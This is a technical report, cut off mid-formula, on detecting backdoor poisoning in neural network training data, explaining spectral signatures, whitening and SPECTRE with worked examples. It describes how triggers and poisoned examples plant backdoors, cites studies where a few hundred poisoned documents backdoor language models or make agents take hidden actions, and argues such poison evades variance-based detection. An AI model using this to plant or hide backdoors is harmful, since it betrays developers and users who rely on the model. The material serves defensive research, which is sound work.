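# Linear and nonlinear detection of backdoor poisoning in neural network training data

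## What a poisoned training set looks like to a defender

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network behave as an attacker chooses when an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping altered examples into the training data, which is called backdoor poisoning. One family of defences searches the training data for these examples so that someone can remove them. Many of these searches are linear, meaning that they treat each example as a point in space and look for points unusually far out in some direction. Nonlinear searches use more complicated relations between the numbers that describe an example. Which kind finds the poison depends on where the trigger moves the data and, separately, on what the defender already knows.

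### Fifty cars filed under "cat"

A training set might contain 50,000 photographs in ten classes of 5,000, including cars and cats. An attacker who contributes to the set pastes a small white square into the corner of 50 car photographs and labels them "cat". The square is the trigger, the 50 photographs are the poisoned examples, and "cat" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. A network trained on this set learns what cats look like, but it also learns that a white square means "cat", because that rule fits the poisoned examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes experiments with nearly the same set-up, a 3×3 white square and a changed label.

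The poison fraction is the share of examples that are poisoned. It is 50 in 50,000, or 0.1%, across the whole training set, and 50 in 5,050, or about 1%, among the photographs now labeled "cat". A detector that examines one class at a time works with the larger fraction.

The attack success rate measures whether the backdoor took hold. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, define it as the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class. (A cat with a white square that the network calls a cat proves nothing, so cats stay out of the count.)

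A backdoored network can look normal to a user who checks its accuracy only on clean images. In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read any handwritten digit with a single bright pixel in the corner as the next digit up. The backdoored network's average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. On digits with the bright pixel, the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time.

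Gu and colleagues thought it notable that their attack worked when only 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Attacks now work with far smaller fractions. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors only on attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time, and one of those attacks poisons 0.1% of the training set. In the 183 defence papers reviewed in *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), the usual poisoned fractions are 1% and 5% of the whole training set.

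### Poison whose labels look correct

Anyone who looks through the training images will notice a car labeled as a cat. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) raised this objection to existing attacks in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and created poisoned images that pass human inspection. These images have plausible labels but are altered to be hard to classify from their content, so the network relies on the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses the field's usual terms, "dirty-label" for poison with false labels and "clean-label" for poison whose labels look right.

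Whether a poisoned image has a false label matters for a detector as much as for a human inspector. A car with a white square, labeled "cat", stands out from the other images in its class both because of the square and because it is a car. If the image is a real cat, only the attacker's changes to the picture make it unusual. A detector that does well on falsely labeled images may therefore succeed partly because the images are in the wrong class.

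When poisoned images keep their correct labels, the attacker can use only images from the target class, so the poison can be a small fraction of the whole set but a large fraction of that class. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 50,000 small images in 100 classes, Abad and colleagues note that poisoning an entire class amounts to only 1% of the data. Fifty poisoned images in one class make up 0.1% of the set and 10% of the class. Most of the defences in their review were tested only against false-label attacks, so there is less published evidence on correct-label poison than one would expect from the number of papers.

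### Who controls what, and where a defender can look

The attacker in the car example only supplies data. *RPP* (2026) separates this case from attacks in which the adversary manipulates the model itself. Gu and colleagues' attacker was of the second, more powerful kind, running the training and able to adjust its settings. Their figures therefore show what a backdoor does, but give less evidence of what someone who only contributes data can achieve. Even so, a contributor may know a lot about the system. Qi and colleagues let theirs alter up to half of the data and know the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences that the victim might use. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that a backdoor also needs someone to present the trigger once the system is running.

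*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) sorts defences by whether they examine the training examples, the inputs that arrive at deployment, or the trained model. This report covers detection among the training examples and identifies any evidence that comes from the other two, because the conditions differ. A defender who screens live inputs may have a clean period to learn from before the attack begins, whereas one who screens a training set has the poison mixed in from the start.

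Defenders who search the training examples usually still use a trained model. In the common procedure, which Qi and colleagues call "post-hoc", the defender trains a network on the suspect data and lets the backdoor form. The defender then feeds every training example through the network and records its representation, the vector of internal activations that the network computes. The defender uses these representations to decide which examples are suspect, removes them, and trains a fresh network on the rest.

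A defender has to remove the right examples. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues deleted only the poisoned images and retrained, and the average attack success rate was 1.11%. When they instead deleted random images, matching the number their detector had flagged in each class, the rate stayed at 93.56%.

### Points, directions and shadows

A representation may hold thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see the geometry. Suppose each example is a point on a sheet of paper, and the clean points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upward from left to right.

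The **mean**, $\mu$, is the cloud's centre of gravity. A direction is an arrow $u$ of length one that starts there. The **projection** of a point $x$ onto that direction is the length of the shadow that the point casts on the arrow's line, with a minus sign if the shadow falls behind the mean:

$$p = u^\top (x-\mu)$$

The projection of $x-\mu$ onto $u$ is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The **variance along a direction** is the average of the squared projections, so it is large in directions where the cloud is long and small where it is thin.

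The **covariance** of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from the mean. It is positive when the two tend to rise together, as they do in the sloping cloud. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a table of all the variances and covariances, and the variance along any unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. The first **principal direction** is the one with the largest variance. Each later one has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

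Suppose four clean points lie at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), measured from their mean. Each coordinate has variance 5, and the covariance is 4. The variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it, so the rising diagonal is the first principal direction. A new point at (2, −2) is within the clean range on both axes, but it lies 2.8 units from the diagonal, while no clean point is more than 1.4 units away. A defender who checked each coordinate separately would miss this point, but could catch it by measuring distance from the diagonal.

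A **subspace** is the flat region that a few directions span through the mean, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two. Projecting a point onto a subspace means moving it to the nearest point there. The distance moved is the residual, which one group of detectors relies on. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), which screens the live inputs of a mobile-network controller, describes each short window of traffic by 160 numbers and uses the subspace spanned by the 20 leading principal directions of clean traffic.

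### What makes a detector linear

A detector gives each example a score, with higher scores for more suspicious examples. A **linear detector** computes the score from projections onto fixed directions. The defender may choose the directions by looking at the data, but afterwards they are the same for every example. The score is then a single projection, or a sum of squared projections

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\big(u_i^\top (x-\mu)\big)^2, \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

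or the square root of such a sum. The limits on what may happen after the projecting are necessary. With enough directions the projections contain the whole example, and if any function of them were allowed, every detector would count as linear.

Strictly speaking, the formula is quadratic, because an example twice as far from the mean scores four times as high. Squared residuals are also quadratic, as are the squared projections that spectral signatures use to score examples along the direction of greatest variance. Researchers still call these methods linear because they use only fixed linear projections of each example. The term covers only what the detector does with the vector it receives, even though the network that produced the vector is nonlinear.

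A **nonlinear detector** uses relations between coordinates that linear scores cannot capture. Suppose the clean points lie along a U-shaped curve and a poisoned point sits between the two arms. Under a linear score, whether a projection onto one direction or a sum of squared projections, a point on the straight line between two others never scores higher than both. The poisoned point lies between two clean points in this way, so any threshold low enough to flag it also flags clean data. A detector that measures distance from the curve can flag the poisoned point alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether real triggers place examples in such gaps.

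Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, is nonlinear by the definition above, though it may look linear. It rebuilds each suspect representation as a weighted average of clean ones and examines the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Because SCR chooses new weights for each example and doesn't allow negative ones, this difference is not a fixed projection.

### What the defender holds

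Some defenders have only the suspect data. They don't know whether it is poisoned or, if it is, what the trigger, target class and poison fraction are. Others also have a trusted clean set, a small collection they know is free of poison, perhaps because they took the photographs themselves. Qi and colleagues assume 250 to 2,000 such images for CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues assume 30 per class. The best-equipped defenders have examples they know are poisoned.

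A **labelled detector** is fitted on examples marked as poisoned or clean. "Label" here means that mark, not a class such as "car" or "cat". An **unlabelled detector** has no examples of poison to learn from. A trusted clean set does not make a detector labelled, but it is an advantage and deserves a mention whenever a detector has one. Marked poison is the most demanding requirement. Abad and colleagues object that a defence relying on it would need samples of every attack it might face.

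Both linear and nonlinear detectors can be trained with or without labels, so a comparison that changes both properties at once cannot show which one made the difference. In Uddin and colleagues' deployment experiments, for example, when the trigger disturbed the same measurements that the controller relies on, a linear residual did little better than guessing against three of four attacks, while a small neural network separated triggered from clean windows perfectly. But the residual had seen only clean traffic, whereas the neural network had trained on labelled windows of both kinds and used hand-built features. The result shows that the data contained enough information to detect the trigger, but not that a nonlinear detector would have found it without training on poisoned examples. Testing that would require giving both detectors the same data and labels.

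The comparison between SCR and other defenses was also unequal in smaller ways. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned examples, which no real defender would know. They gave FLARE no clean images, while SCR had 30 per class.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A defender sets a threshold and flags every example that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples that are flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

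AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

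These numbers can make a detector look more useful than it is when poisoned examples are rare. In the earlier example of 50 poisoned photographs among 50,000, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that about 500 of the 49,950 clean photographs are flagged. A detector that catches all 50 poisoned photographs at that rate flags about 550 in total, of which one in eleven is poisoned. For even half of the flagged photographs to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%. AUROC hides this problem. If every poisoned photograph ranks above exactly 99% of the clean ones, AUROC is 0.99, but about 500 clean photographs still rank above all the poisoned ones.

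Yang and colleagues tested a case of exactly this size, an attack on CIFAR-100 that keeps the labels correct and uses an attribute of the pictured object as its trigger. The counts below are converted from their percentages for five of the nine detectors.

| Detector | What the defender held besides the data | Poisoned images caught, of 50 | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 30 clean images per class | 50 | about 55 |
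| SPECTRE | target class and number of poisoned images | 50 | almost none |
| Confusion Training | 30 clean images per class | 49 | about 900 |
| Beatrix | 30 clean images per class | 47 | about 1,900 |
| FLARE | nothing | 0 | about 500 |

How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. A defender who deletes them and retrains can tolerate many false alarms. Across the CIFAR-10 attacks, SCR flagged about 2% of the clean images, yet the retrained networks averaged 94.61% accuracy, compared with 94.87% after removing exactly the poisoned images. The defender can tolerate far fewer if a person will inspect each flagged image, or if the goal is to find out whether there was an attack at all.

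## Scoring examples along the direction of greatest variance

A defender who has no data known to be clean can still find the direction in which the examples of a class vary most. If the poisoned examples form a small group some distance from the rest, they increase the class's variance in their own direction and lie far out along it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a linear detector based on this idea, which doesn't need examples labelled as clean or poisoned. Researchers were still tuning it in 2025.

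### From suspect data to a cleaned training set

The procedure is of the post-hoc kind and has seven steps.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take all the examples that carry one class label and record the representation $r_i$ of each.
3. Subtract the class mean $\hat\mu$ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
4. Find the top right singular vector of $M$. This is the unit vector $v$ along which the squared projections have the largest sum, so it is the first principal direction of the class.
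5. Score each example by its squared projection, $\tau_i = \big(v^\top(r_i-\hat\mu)\big)^2$. Squaring treats both ends of the direction alike, since the poison could lie at either.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

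The defender only has to supply the upper bound in step 6. Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. With a correct bound, the procedure removes 375 images from that class and 375 from each of the nine unpoisoned classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean. The procedure would remove about as many images from a training set that nobody had attacked, so it can clean a set but cannot be used to determine whether an attack occurred.

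### How a small group changes the covariance

Suppose a fraction $e$ of the class is poisoned, and let $D$ be the vector from the mean of the clean examples to the mean of the poisoned ones. The mean of the whole class lies a fraction $e$ of the way along $D$. Relative to the class mean, the clean mean is at $-eD$ and the poisoned mean is at $(1-e)D$.

Each group contributes to the covariance of the class its own internal covariance, $\Sigma_C$ for clean and $\Sigma_P$ for poisoned, plus a term for the position of its mean. The two position terms add up to

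$$(1-e)\,e^2 DD^\top + e\,(1-e)^2 DD^\top = e(1-e)\,DD^\top,$$

and the whole covariance is

$$\Sigma = (1-e)\,\Sigma_C + e\,\Sigma_P + e(1-e)\,DD^\top .$$

The last term adds variance $e(1-e)(u^\top D)^2$ in a direction $u$. This added variance is largest when $u$ points along $D$ and zero when $u$ is perpendicular to $D$. For an offset of length 20, the added variance along $D$ is 0.0475 × 400 = 19 with 5% poison and about 4 with 1% poison.

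Whether this is enough to turn $v$ toward the poison depends on how much the clean data vary in other directions. Suppose the clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and the poison has the same spread but is offset by 20 units at right angles to the wide direction. At 5% poison, the variance is 20 along $D$ and 100 along the wide direction. The first principal direction is still the wide one, so the poisoned examples get ordinary scores even though they lie 20 standard deviations from the clean ones along $D$. The offset would have to exceed about 46 at 5% poison, or 100 at 1%, for $v$ to point toward the poison. Whitening is meant to address this problem by rescaling the data so that clean variation is equally large in every direction.

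### How far apart the groups have to be

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the direction $v$ separates the groups. Let $s^2$ be a bound on the variance of each group in every direction, and let the poison be less than half of the class. The condition is

$$|D|^2 \ge \frac{6s^2}{e}.$$

If this condition holds, there is a threshold on distance from the class mean along $v$ with less than a fraction $e$ of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction $e$ of the poisoned examples below it. The required offset, $|D| = s\sqrt{6/e}$, grows as poisoned examples become rarer.

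| Poison fraction in the class | Sufficient distance between the means, in units of $s$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 11.0 |
| 1% | 24.5 |
| 0.1% | 77.5 |

An example with 5% poison, $s = 1$ and $|D|^2 = 120$ illustrates the proof. The offset between the two means alone gives the class a variance of at least 0.0475 × 120 = 5.7 along $D$, so the variance along $v$, the direction of greatest variance, is also at least 5.7. The spread within the groups contributes at most 1, so the offset must contribute at least 4.7. Therefore $0.0475\,(v^\top D)^2 \ge 4.7$, and the two means are at least 9.9 apart along $v$, which is most of the full distance of about 11.

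By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $1/t^2$ of the points in any distribution lie more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean, so at most 5% of either group lies more than 4.47 from its own mean along $v$. The class mean is about 0.5 from the clean mean and 9.4 from the poisoned one. A threshold just under 5 from the class mean therefore leaves at most 5% of the clean examples beyond it and at most 5% of the poisoned examples within it.

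The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst possible distribution. In a bell-shaped distribution, fewer than one point in 100,000 lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from the mean. If clean variation were equal in all directions, both groups were bell-shaped and data were unlimited, a poisoned group making up 1% of the class would need an offset of only about 6 standard deviations instead of 24.5. The vector $v$ would then lie along the line between the two groups' means, and a threshold of 3 standard deviations would flag about 0.3% of the clean examples and miss about 0.2% of the poisoned ones.

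The condition also doesn't guarantee complete removal of the poisoned examples. At 5% poison, it allows as many clean examples as poisoned ones beyond the threshold, and the clean ones could have the higher scores. For real training sets, which are finite, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10, which raises the required distance to 14.1 at 5% poison and 31.6 at 1%. They also require a number of examples that grows with the number of coordinates divided by $e$.

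### What happened on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet, a common image network, using the representations from one of its last layers. Their triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, in various colors and positions. They put the trigger on images from one class, relabeled them as another, and added 250 or 500 of them to the target class's 5,000 clean images. They call these amounts 5% and 10%, though the poisoned images make up 4.8% and 9.1% of the enlarged class.

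Poisoning raised the largest singular value of $M$ much more than the second. A singular value is the square root of the sum of squared projections along its direction. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest from 1,194 to 1,613 and the second from 1,116 to 1,207.

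These figures allow a rough check of the condition. The poisoned cars moved the mean of the cat class by 7.3. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the plot of scores that Tran and colleagues show, the means of the clean and poisoned images were eleven times that distance apart, or about 81. The standard deviation of the clean cats in their widest direction was about $1{,}017/\sqrt{5{,}000} = 14.4$, so the gap was about 5.6 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 4.0 for the birds. The condition requires 8.1 at this poison fraction, so neither attack meets it. Yet the method missed none of the 500 poisoned cars and only 7 of the 500 poisoned planes in what appear to be the same two attacks.

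A selection of the runs shows the range of outcomes.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a network trained without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
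| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Of the 36 ResNet runs that Tran and colleagues list, 20 had no poisoned images left after filtering, 12 had one to nine, and four had ten or more. Those four all started with 250 poisoned images and a backdoor that worked less than 90% of the time. A partly formed backdoor thus tended to leave a weaker signal, but it also needed less cleaning, since even the 57 poisoned images left in the worst run did not bring it back. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93% throughout. Results were similar on VGG, an older network design, where 13 of 18 runs had no poisoned images left and the worst had 23 of 500.

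All these attacks used false labels, so both the trigger and the wrong class contribute to $D$. The experiments don't show how much of the separation would remain if the labels were correct.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a more varied clean class. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they reversed the attack and labeled poisoned pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained. But cats and dogs are similar, so merging them probably adds much less clean variation than the worked example above has.

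When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to raw pixels, the poison did not stand out, even when they turned off the random flips and shifts that move a trigger around during training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes only three of them, so the variation in backgrounds and lighting hides it. The method needs a network that has amplified the trigger, which training often produces but does not guarantee. It also needs the right score, since poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily when Tran and colleagues scored each representation by its length or its projection onto a random direction.

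### A replication that left most of the poison behind

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, got much worse results from spectral signatures. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 400 poisoned images to the 800 genuine ones in the target class. Spectral signatures removed between 0 and 174 of the poisoned images, and 101 on average. On three pairs of traffic signs, with 800 poisoned images each, the method removed 23, 105 and 215. After retraining, the backdoors still worked on 55% to 97% of triggered images.

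The share of examples removed explains part of this. Wang and colleagues removed 15%, which is the right amount when 10% of the examples are poisoned, but a third of each ImageNet target class was poisoned. They could have removed at most 180 of the 400 poisoned images, however good the scores were. On the most successful pair, 174 of the 180 removed images were poisoned, so the ranking was excellent but the cut-off removed too few images.

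On other pairs, the ranking was no better than random removal. Removing 15% of a class at random would remove 60 of 400 poisoned images on average, but in two of the ten ImageNet pairs the method removed only 0 and 56. For the traffic signs, random removal would average 120 of 800, and the method removed fewer in two of the three pairs. In these cases the highest scores went disproportionately to clean images, as would happen if clean variation determined $v$ and the poisoned images formed a compact group near the middle. Wang and colleagues expect poisoned representations to vary less than clean ones.

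Some of the attacks in their study were also harder to detect than those of 2018. In the "hidden trigger" attack, the poisoned images look like members of the target class, and their representations mix with those of the genuine images. On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the poisoned examples marked, and it separated the two groups with only 68% to 77% accuracy. A better choice of $v$ would probably not have made the method work there. Each ImageNet class also had fewer examples (1,200) than coordinates (4,096), while the finite-sample version of the condition needs many more examples.

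Wang and colleagues ran the comparison to support their own detector, PiDAn, which uses clean test images to centre the data, whereas spectral signatures was run without them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the CIFAR-10 results for spectral signatures don't automatically carry over to other data and attacks, though it does little to show that the method fails in general.

### How many directions to use

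The original method scores examples along one direction. Researchers who work on models of computer code usually use several, because ten worked better than one in earlier experiments. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) measured how much the number of directions and other settings matter.

The task was to write short descriptions of Python functions. The poisoned functions contained extra code or renamed variables that left their behavior unchanged, and all had the same false description. These triggers were fixed, varied at random, or adapted to the surrounding code. Free-text descriptions do not sort the data into classes, so the poison fractions of 1%, 5% and 10% refer to the whole training set. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at 1%.

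Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the defense against each of the nine attacks. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, took representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5 (two language models for code), and removed either 10% or 15% of the data. The number of directions made a large difference at the lowest poison fraction. The percentages below are average attack success rates after removal and retraining.

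| Poison fraction in the whole set | 1 to 3 directions | 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The covariance formula may explain the first row. At the same offset, 1% poison adds about a ninth as much variance as 10% poison, so several directions of clean variation can rank above the poison's direction. A detector that uses three directions then misses it, while one that uses ten or more may include it. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer directions are better at 5% and 10% poison, but the evidence is thin because the differences are only 6.4 and 1.5 points, and the uncertainty on each average is between 6 and 12 points.

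The method did best at 1% poison, even though it should weaken as poison gets rarer. Much of this is due to how much data was removed. At 1% poison, removing 10% or 15% of the data takes out ten to fifteen times as many examples as are poisoned, so even a mediocre ranking can catch nearly all the poison. At 10% poison, the same removal takes out at most 1.5 times as many examples as are poisoned, so the ranking has to be very good to catch nearly all of it.

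Whether the attack survives retraining depends on how much poison remains in the data. Removing nine-tenths of the poison from a set that had 10% still leaves slightly more than 1%, which was enough for complete attack success in these experiments. Le and colleagues found that the share of clean examples in the remaining data was a much better guide to attack success after retraining than the share of poison removed, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31 respectively.

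Le and colleagues also compared the best of their 28 versions with the setting from earlier studies, which used ten directions and removed 1.5 times the poison fraction. The best version did better against five of the nine attacks. The largest gain was against random triggers at 5% poison, where attack success fell from 100% to 4.3%. Against the same kind of trigger at 10% poison, no version brought attack success below 99%. They report an average gain of 41.67 points, but this covers only six attacks, including one that both settings reduced to zero. The average gain over all nine attacks is about 28 points.

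A defender could not expect to do even that well, because Le and colleagues picked the best version by measuring attack success, which requires knowing the trigger. CodeBERT's representations worked better against fixed and random triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78% to 67%, but also removed more clean examples.

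On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, going from 10 to 50 directions at 1% poison halved attack success for two kinds of trigger, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. Fixed triggers still succeeded every time. (All these figures are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests very few test cases.)

### When the number of poisoned documents stays fixed

Experiments on images and code usually set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. An attacker who posts text on the web controls the number of poisoned documents, but the percentage also depends on how much other text the developer collects. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than the percentage.

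Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked in models of every size when there were 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few for any of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an already trained model, to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

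This weakens a test based on variance. With $m$ poisoned examples among $n$, the poison adds a variance of about $(m/n)|D|^2$. Each doubling of the clean data halves that contribution, while the backdoor works as well as before. The sufficient distance, $s\sqrt{6n/m}$, grows with the square root of the amount of data. If we treat the shares of text as shares of examples, the distance is about 410 standard deviations for the smallest model and 1,940 for the largest.

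Since the condition is only sufficient, those distances do not prove that the method would fail, but the added variance also suggests that it would. An offset of 6 standard deviations, slightly more than in the CIFAR-10 attacks, would add less than a ten-thousandth of $s^2$ at the largest model's poison fraction. Ordinary unevenness in the clean data would be greater than that, so $v$ would follow the clean data. The poisoned examples would be as far from the clean ones as if they were more common, but too rare to influence $v$.

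Souly and colleagues did not run a detector, so this is an inference from the formula, and the offset could be much larger in language models. A defender could try to raise the poison fraction by scoring smaller groups of documents separately, as the image method does with classes. Random groups would not help, because on average each has the same fraction as the whole. Groups by source or topic would help only if the poison were concentrated in a few of them. The seven-step procedure ends by retraining the network, which for a large language model means repeating pretraining.

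Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviors need more poison. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes a software agent carry out a hidden extra action. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, though the threshold was higher. However, the runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, and poison made up at least 19% of the data whenever the backdoor formed, so the results provide little evidence about detecting rare poison.

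Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable product. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), then trained the models further on clean data only. When the trigger was ordinary text, their 4-billion-parameter model carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

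Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment does not test whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as the data grow. Some attacks still succeeded at a poison fraction of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. At that fraction, the sufficient distance is about 1,100 standard deviations.

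## Correcting for ordinary variation by whitening and clustering

Spectral signatures miss the poison when ordinary differences between clean examples, such as pose or lighting, determine the direction of greatest variance. A defender can correct for this by whitening the data first, or can test whether the class consists of two groups.

### A loud direction and a quiet one

Suppose the clean examples of a class have variance 25 along one direction and 1 along every other. An attacker poisons 5% of the class. The poisoned examples have the same spread as the clean ones but are shifted by 5 along one of the low-variance directions, which raises the variance there to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 = 2.19. This is still far below 25, so spectral signatures score the examples along the high-variance direction and do no better than guessing.

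Whitening replaces each example $x$ with

$$z=\Sigma_C^{-1/2}(x-\mu_C),$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\Sigma_C$ are the mean and covariance of the clean examples. In this case it divides the loud coordinate by 5 and leaves the quiet ones alone. Clean variance is now 1 in every direction, and the poisoned direction stands out with 2.19.

If the attacker instead shifts the poison by 5 along the loud direction, whitening shrinks the shift to 1. The variance along that direction is then 1.05, compared with 1 in other directions, so the poison is nearly invisible. Even a defender who knew the right direction and the clean mean would get an AUROC of only 0.64 from squared distances, compared with more than 0.999 for the quiet shift. Whitening cannot fix this because most of the poisoned examples overlap with clean ones.

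What counts after whitening is the length of the whitened offset,

$$\rho=\sqrt{D^\top\Sigma_C^{-1}D},$$

which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. It is 5 for the quiet shift and 1 for the loud one. If poison and clean data have the same spread, the whitened variance is $1+e(1-e)\rho^2$ along the offset and 1 in every other direction.

### How much added variance a finite sample can show

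These are the variances a defender would see with unlimited data. In a finite sample, some direction always has above-average variance by chance. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For 5,000 examples in 64 dimensions, that is 1.24, well above the 1.05 that the loud shift produces.

Random matrix theory gives a threshold for this problem. In the "spiked covariance" model, every direction has variance 1 except one, which has $1+\theta$. When $d$ and $n$ are both large, the top direction of the sample leans toward the true one only if

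$$\theta>\sqrt{d/n}.$$

Below the threshold, the largest sample variance is about what it would be without the spike, and its direction gives almost no information about the spike's direction. This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, first described in 2005.

For 64 dimensions and 5,000 examples the threshold is $\sqrt{0.0128}=0.113$. The quiet shift adds 1.19, about ten times as much as it needs to. The loud shift adds 0.0475, less than half of what it needs. Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the sample's top direction and the true one is about

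$$\frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta},\qquad \gamma=d/n,$$

which gives an angle of about 8 degrees for the quiet shift.

Setting $e(1-e)\rho^2$ equal to the threshold gives the smallest whitened offset that shows up in a class of 5,000 examples. The second row uses 4,096 dimensions, as do some of the representations in the experiments below.

| Dimensions | 5% poison | 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
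| 64 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4,096 | 4.4 | 9.6 |

A defender therefore gains a lot by discarding dimensions, as long as the poison's direction is kept. Detection can still be weak above the threshold. At an offset of 1.5, even a detector with exactly the right direction would reach an AUROC of only about 0.76. All these figures also assume that the defender knows the clean covariance, which someone with only a suspect training set does not.

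### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned data. Its detector needs an estimate of the poison fraction, but no trusted clean set or examples marked as poison. The training, removal and retraining are the same as for spectral signatures, but the scoring takes four steps.

1. Project the representations of one class onto their $k$ leading principal directions.
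2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator, one that a small share of bad points cannot move far.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Give each example a "quantum entropy" score.

The score in step 4 is a compromise between two simpler ones. A defender could use the squared length of the whitened example, which counts all directions equally, or its squared projection onto the top direction, which ignores all the others. With $\tilde\Sigma$ for the covariance of the whitened class and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ for its largest variance, the quantum entropy score is

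$$\tau=\frac{z^\top Qz}{\operatorname{Tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right).$$

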